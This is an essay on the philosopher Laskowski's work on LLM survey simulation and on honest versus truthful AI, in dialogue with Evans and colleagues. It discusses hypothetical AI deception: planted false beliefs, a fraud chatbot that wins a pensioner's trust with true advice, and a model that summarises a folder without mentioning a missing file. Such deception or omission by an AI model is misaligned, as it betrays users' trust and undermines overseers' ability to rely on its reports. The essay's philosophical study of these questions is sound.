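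A footnote supports the claim about change with remarks by John Rawls, Shelly Kagan and T. M. Scanlon, and with Laskowski's own article on epistemic modesty. The example of LGBT issues is more convincing than these sources. Scanlon's remark, for example, is that working out the terms of moral justification is an "unending task", which could be true even if public opinion never changed.

The obvious objection is that developers now update their models often. If changes in moral opinion show up in what people write, a company could keep a model current by training it on recent text, without any psychologist running an experiment. To answer this objection, Harding and colleagues would need to show that models don't reliably pick up such changes, but they don't discuss whether models do.

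*ChronoCulture* (2026) provides some evidence for that. It compared six models' predictions with survey answers from the same countries in different years. The models often captured a country's attitudes at one time, but their predictions varied too little between years, even when attitudes had shifted strongly. Telling a model which year to consider didn't reliably help. The study tested how well models represent past changes, so a newly trained model might still be accurate about the present, but a psychologist couldn't assume this without asking people.

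Updates to a model can also change its answers for reasons unrelated to public opinion. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several chatbots in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Most had drifted only slightly further after 25 days than after one. The exception was Mistral, whose average drift on presidential actions rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because of a single change to its system. The chatbots were giving their own judgements rather than imitating voters, but someone using an updated model to track public opinion could mistake a shift like this for a change in public opinion.

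Better methods may reduce some of these errors. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) used a survey in which people had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Their answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Simulated people's answers crossed it in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases under existing methods and in 7.4% under the paper's new method. The new method removes false changes within a single model, but not those that an update might cause.

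Even if models never learn to follow changes in opinion, the fourth reply shows only that somebody has to keep asking people what they think, perhaps every few years. A model might be accurate enough in the meantime, so not every study may need human participants. The second reply proves more because it applies to each new scenario as it comes up, and the evidence since 2023 has mostly supported it.

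### Later projects on AI

The CAIS profile announces Laskowski's project on a "moral conscience" for AI but gives no details of which systems, or which assumptions about morality, he has in mind. One system of this general kind is Delphi, which its developers trained on many people's moral judgements. A metaethicist could ask whether such a system learns what is right or only what people think is right, but it isn't known whether Laskowski plans to discuss this. As of January 2026, he lists no publication or talk on the project.

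Laskowski commented on Pamela Robinson's "The Hard Problem of Value Alignment" in 2024, but he lists no published version of his comments. Robinson's related paper "The AI-design Regress", published in *Philosophical Studies*, is about the difficulties of designing AI systems to make moral decisions, according to MINT Lab.

Laskowski and Erin Taylor, a philosopher at Washington and Lee University, also have a small grant from CustomGPT.ai, which sells tools for building chatbots. They planned to study whether generative AI could help institutional review boards, the committees that check the ethics of research on people, including by assessing the consent forms that patients sign in biomedical research. His CV values the grant at $3,000, but according to *CustomGPT.ai Welcomes Three More Recipients of its AI Research Grants*, recipients get a free six-month licence worth about that much.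 The company was still taking applications for the programme until the end of May 2024. His CV lists no results from the project.

### The statement on extinction risk

While he was a fellow at CAIS, Laskowski signed its public statement on extinction risk, which came out on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio topped the list of signatories, and that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, had not signed.

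A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) archived the following day lists "N. G. Laskowski", with his new post at Maryland, next to Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and another fellow, Nathaniel Sharadin. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

His signature shows that he thought the risk serious enough to deserve priority, but not how likely he thought extinction was or how he thought it might happen, because the statement doesn't mention either. He has not published an argument about the risk. None of the publications or talks on his January 2026 CV is about catastrophic risk, and the article on research participants doesn't mention it.

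## Why does he want AI systems to be honest and not only truthful?

Laskowski thinks that honesty is mainly a matter of keeping trust, and that telling the truth is only one way to do it. He and Howard began developing this view as an account of human honesty, with support from the Honesty Project at Wake Forest University. The project's working definition of honesty was "being concerned with being truthful in thought and action". Laskowski and Howard proposed an account centred on norms of trust instead. They planned four papers and a book, much of it about being honest with oneself. One of the papers was to be about character in online exchanges.

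### Cheating and lying

In "Honesty and Bad Faith", published in *Political Philosophy* in 2026, Howard and Laskowski reject the idea that lying is the model for all dishonesty. The paper's abstract, in the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), mentions bullshit and brazen dishonesty as problems for that idea. A bullshitter, in the sense philosophers take from Harry Frankfurt, doesn't care whether what he says is true. A car salesman who makes up a fuel consumption figure may have no idea whether it is false, so he doesn't believe it to be false. A boy with chocolate all over his face who says he never touched the cake believes that what he says is false, but he may not expect to fool anyone. If lying means trying to deceive people with something one believes to be false, neither of them is lying, but both are dishonest.

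Howard and Laskowski compare dishonesty to cheating at a game. A card player with an ace up his sleeve is dishonest even if he says nothing. Honesty also takes more than not being dishonest. A spectator isn't cheating, but she isn't playing honestly either, because she isn't playing. They define acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow".

Allen Stairs (2024), in *Honesty and Trust*, an article for the Maryland philosophy department, explains honesty in speech through the rule that speakers believe what they assert. The rule is constitutive, which means that the practice of assertion wouldn't exist without it. If people didn't normally follow it, listeners couldn't trust speakers. The rule therefore entitles listeners to a certain trust, and honest speakers live up to that trust. Stairs calls this the constitutive norm and trust model.

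In his first example, Bob tells Alice that Carl will be out of town this weekend. Bob doesn't believe this, and may only want Alice's company for himself. He breaks the rule of assertion and so violates the trust that Alice had a right to place in his words. Fran breaks the same rule when Ed, a casual acquaintance, asks how she is in the grocery store and she says "Fine" despite a severe migraine. But by custom, people can set the rule aside in polite exchanges like this one, so Ed had no right to rely on her answer and Fran hasn't violated any legitimate trust.

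It isn't dishonest to betray trust that a listener merely happens to feel. Carol shames Dave by saying something true about him, and Dave may have trusted her not to. But Carol never promised to keep quiet, and assertion doesn't give people a right not to be shamed, so she isn't dishonest, though she may be unkind. The table compares these cases with one in which a speaker chooses true statements to mislead.

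| Case | Believes what is said | Violates legitimate trust | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob says Carl is away | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fran says "Fine" | No | No | No |
| Carol shames Dave with the truth | Yes | No | No |
| A speaker misleads with true statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last case is the hardest to fit into the theory. Suppose Bob had told Alice, "Carl was packing a suitcase this morning", knowing that Carl was taking old clothes to a charity shop. Bob believes what he says, so he has followed the rule. Either the rule entitles Alice to more than Bob's belief in his own words, or conversation has a further rule against misleading people. Stairs's account leaves both possibilities open. Howard and Laskowski's definition seems to require one of them, since it implies that a dishonest person must break some rule.

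A rival account in *Honesty and the Truth* ties honesty to the aim of expressing the truth. If someone says that Girish was playing the trumpet at ten last night, believing that he wasn't, her statement isn't honest even if it is true. Laskowski's view has the same implication. The rival account also implies that Fran's "Fine" isn't honest, which Laskowski could accept while denying that it is dishonest. Games are a better test of the two accounts, because the card player with the hidden ace needn't have expressed anything, true or false, and it is easier to explain what he did wrong by pointing to the rules.

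### The case for truthful AI

The view that Laskowski opposes comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who feared that AI systems might one day tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. They wanted standards to prevent this and asked whether the standards should require truthfulness or honesty. They define the two as follows, where S is any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
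- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

Honesty in this sense is close to what people ordinarily call sincerity, but Laskowski uses the word differently. In his sense, Fran is not dishonest, despite being insincere, and Bob's remark about the suitcase is dishonest even though it is sincere.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness mainly because other people can check it. An inspector can compare a system's statement with the facts. To check its sincerity, she would have to know what the system believes, and it is unclear whether a language model like GPT-3 believes anything. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could also make it so hard to interpret that nobody could identify its beliefs.

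They also worry that a sincere system could mislead people by being wrong. If developers reward a system both for being sincere and for making some false claim, it can do both by coming to believe the claim, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". A developer might even plant a false belief where it would mislead users most and hamper the system least. A large network of AI systems could also mislead people without any part of it being insincere. Similarly, a company has arguably lied, even though its spokeswoman hasn't, when she repeats something that she believes but her colleagues know to be false.

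No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have realised this. Even a statement that is probably true could count as negligent if the system expressed far too much confidence in it. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter. One kind of institution would test systems, and another would rule on statements that someone challenged.

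This standard is deliberately narrow. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to be clear and informative, to admit the limits of their knowledge and not to mislead people with true statements. They call this "broad truthfulness" and think it is too vague to enforce. The narrow standard allows a system to stay silent in nearly all cases. To deal with misleading truths, they suggest that users ask the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. But the victims of a good deception usually don't suspect anything, so they are unlikely to ask.

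Truthfulness isn't always easy to check either. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on deception by language models, notes that the people who judge whether statements are true may be biased. If developers train a system on biased verdicts, it may learn to tell the judges what they want to hear.

### The argument of "Honest AI"

Laskowski makes his case in "Honest AI", a chapter in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society* (2025), edited by Henry Shevlin. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, machine-learning researchers have held that systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would interact with people "truthfully" if they safely benefited humanity. Laskowski argues that designing such systems to be honest is more promising. According to *Book Chapter*, a summary by the MINT lab, his theory of honesty for AI centres on vindicating human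 expectations. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives the steps of his argument, so any reconstruction of the details is partly conjecture.

One of his reasons, clear from his remarks to Stairs, is that people can use true statements to do harm. Criminals could use a truthful chatbot to win somebody's trust as part of a cybercrime. It could, for example, give a pensioner accurate advice about her savings for a month, until she trusts it enough to follow a link it sends her. The chatbot would have betrayed her, but it may never have said anything false, so it would meet the narrow standard of truthfulness. A defender of truthfulness could answer that the fraud would often fail if she asked the chatbot whom it was working for, because it couldn't lie. But she might not ask, and it could decline to answer.

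The chapter was earlier titled "Honest, and not Truthful, AI", according to his profile at the Center for AI Safety, where he began the project as a fellow. In MINT's summary, chatbots should be "not merely" truthful. The difference matters because honesty in Laskowski's sense doesn't require truthfulness. A chatbot playing a murderer in an interactive story can deny the murder without breaking any trust, just as Fran can say she is fine.

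#### Hurka on asymmetries in value

Laskowski draws on work by Thomas Hurka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who published the article "Asymmetries in Value" in 2010. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) explains the best-known asymmetry, between pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick thought that a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. On another view, the pain is worse than the pleasure is good, so preventing the pain is more important than providing the pleasure. On an extreme version of this view, pleasure isn't good at all. Hurka thinks the extreme version is less plausible, since it implies that a life with many intense pleasures and a few mild pains isn't worth living.

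Laskowski may have a similar asymmetry in mind for chatbots. Perhaps it is worse for a chatbot to betray someone's trust than it is good for the chatbot to tell her something true. If so, developers should care more about preventing betrayals than about increasing the number of true statements.

This wouldn't be enough to refute Evans and colleagues, because their standard is also designed to prevent something bad. It penalises falsehoods and doesn't require a system to volunteer truths. Laskowski would also need to show that betrayals of trust, including those that involve no falsehood, are what developers should most want to prevent. The fraud example supports that claim independently of Hurka.

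Asymmetries in value are also difficult to establish. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard points out that to compare a pleasure with a pain, we must first establish that they are equal in amount without already judging how good or bad they are. He imagines adding to his life half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, with the pleasure and the pain equally intense. He can't say confidently whether this would make his life better or worse, and he suspects that his judgement of equal intensity already reflects how much he thinks each matters. Pleasure and pain at least both have intensity and duration, whereas it is hard to think of any common measure for true statements and betrayals.

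#### Replies to Evans and colleagues

The chapter includes what MINT calls a "detailed rebuttal" of Evans and colleagues. They object to sincerity, and Laskowski can answer some of their objections because he understands honesty differently. A system with a convenient delusion is sincere, but it still lets down users who had a right to expect that nobody had planted false beliefs in it. Likewise, customers can trust a network of AI systems as a single product, and that product can betray them even if each part is sincere.

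He has more trouble with the objection about checking. An inspector can't tell whether a chatbot has vindicated people's legitimate expectations until she knows which expectations are legitimate. Evans and colleagues rejected broad truthfulness because it was too vague to enforce, and they could reject honesty in his sense for the same reason. He can reply that a standard for designing AI systems doesn't have to be enforceable by a regulator. This is a good reply, but it would mean that the two sides are partly answering different questions, since a developer could aim at honesty while a regulator tested for negligent falsehoods.

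#### The ideal observer

MINT also says that Laskowski proposes an approach to alignment inspired by the ideal observer tradition in ethics. On an ideal observer theory, calling something good means that a fully informed and impartial person, thinking calmly and imagining everything vividly, would approve of it. A designer can use such an observer as a test without accepting this definition of "good".

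The observer's most natural role in a theory of honesty would be to decide which expectations a chatbot should vindicate. People's actual expectations are a poor guide, since some users expect a chatbot to know everything and others expect it to agree with them. An observer who knew how the system worked and had no stake in the company's profits would presumably reject both. But engineers can't consult an ideal observer, so they would have to rely on a committee, a survey or another AI system, any of which could be biased. Evans and colleagues face a similar problem and warn that political interests could capture the institutions that decide what is true.

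### Who sets the rules for a chatbot?

The norms for chatbots are harder to identify than the rules of chess, because chatbots are newer and take part in many different activities. *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel 2023) argues that the norms should depend on the kind of conversation, such as science, democratic debate or creative exchange. Norms also vary with the kind of utterance. If a chatbot says that it is raining in London, people can check whether this is true. If a medical app tells a user to seek therapy immediately, its advice is neither true nor false, and what matters is whether it suits her needs. This supports Laskowski's case for honesty, because a rule about true statements doesn't cover advice, yet a patient clearly trusts an app to advise her well.

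Design also affects what users expect. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025) suggests that people naturally tend to treat chatbots as persons, and predicts that the most powerful companies will make them as human-like as they can, with realistic faces and elaborate backstories. A lonely user might come to expect a friend's loyalty from such a system. The company would have a weak excuse if it compared her to Dave, who expected something that nobody had given him a right to expect. Carol did nothing to encourage Dave, but the company designed its product to invite this kind of trust.

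Laskowski accepts that honesty is relative to a set of norms. He told Stairs that when politicians on the campaign trail promise things they know they won't do, "perhaps they're not being dishonest", depending on how much trust the norms of campaigning allow. He regards this relativity as a strength of the view, and adds that people with different sets of norms may negotiate a third.

Making honesty depend on the norms in force is also risky when applied to AI. A company could write in its terms of service that users shouldn't rely on anything its chatbot says. If everyone came to accept that, the chatbot could make things up and still be honest by those norms. Laskowski can say that these would be bad norms, as he says of political campaigns, where he thinks people should have put stronger norms in place earlier. But then an honest chatbot is only as safe as the norms it follows, and much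 of the work of making it safe is choosing them. Users can do little to negotiate these norms, since the company writes the terms.

### Can a system without beliefs be honest?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz doubt that chatbots are the kind of agents that can apologise. They argue that a chatbot produces the words of an apology because people say such things, and conclude that "chatbot apologies are bullshit". The same doubt applies to honesty. The rule of assertion in Stairs's article requires speakers to believe what they say, so Laskowski still partly faces the problem that Evans and colleagues raised about belief. Being entrusted with a rule also seems to require the ability to understand it and take responsibility for following it.

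Laskowski could change the rule for chatbots, for instance by requiring their statements to fit the evidence available to them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a similar approach. They remain agnostic about whether AI systems could have minds and prefer to interpret their own claims about chatbots without referring to mental states. Games provide some support for this approach, since a chess program can follow the rules of chess whether or not it believes anything.

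But it would be odd to praise the program for its honesty. If it made illegal moves, people would blame the programmers. Perhaps users place their trust in the company, and an honest chatbot is one that lets the company keep that trust. Or a chatbot may be more like an organisation. Deborah Tollefsen, whose work the Honesty Project also supported, set out to show that an organisation's honesty or dishonesty doesn't depend only on the character of its members. But organisations have members with minds, who can understand what others have entrusted to them.

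### How to measure honesty

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the current difficulty with measuring sincerity. Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings to find out what it assesses as true. This lets them distinguish dishonesty, where the model states something it "believes" to be false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. Without this insight, honesty is "operationally undefined".

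Even a good test of sincerity can be hard to interpret. When the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* newsletter introduced a paper on measuring honesty in AI systems, a reader objected to describing the results as dishonesty, since more capable models might just be better at taking on whatever role the prompt implies. Laskowski's view suggests a way to settle such disputes. If the user asked for the role, she has set the ordinary rule aside, as Ed and Fran do. If someone else assigned the role and she doesn't know about it, the model may be violating her trust.

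An example that isn't Laskowski's shows how a test of honesty in his sense might work. Suppose a user asks an AI model to summarise all the reports in a folder, but one file is missing and the model summarises the rest without saying so. The model needn't have stated anything false or contradicted any belief, so it could pass as both truthful and sincere by Evans and colleagues' definitions. But someone who hands over a task normally has a right to be told what kept it from being completed. Testers can remove a file and see whether the model reports that it is missing, without first finding out what the model believes.

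Such a test would show that the model had failed to do what its user trusted it to do, but not that it had been dishonest, because a careless assistant might also forget to mention the missing file. To tell dishonesty from carelessness, researchers would need to know whether the model had registered that the file was missing, which is close to knowing what it believed.
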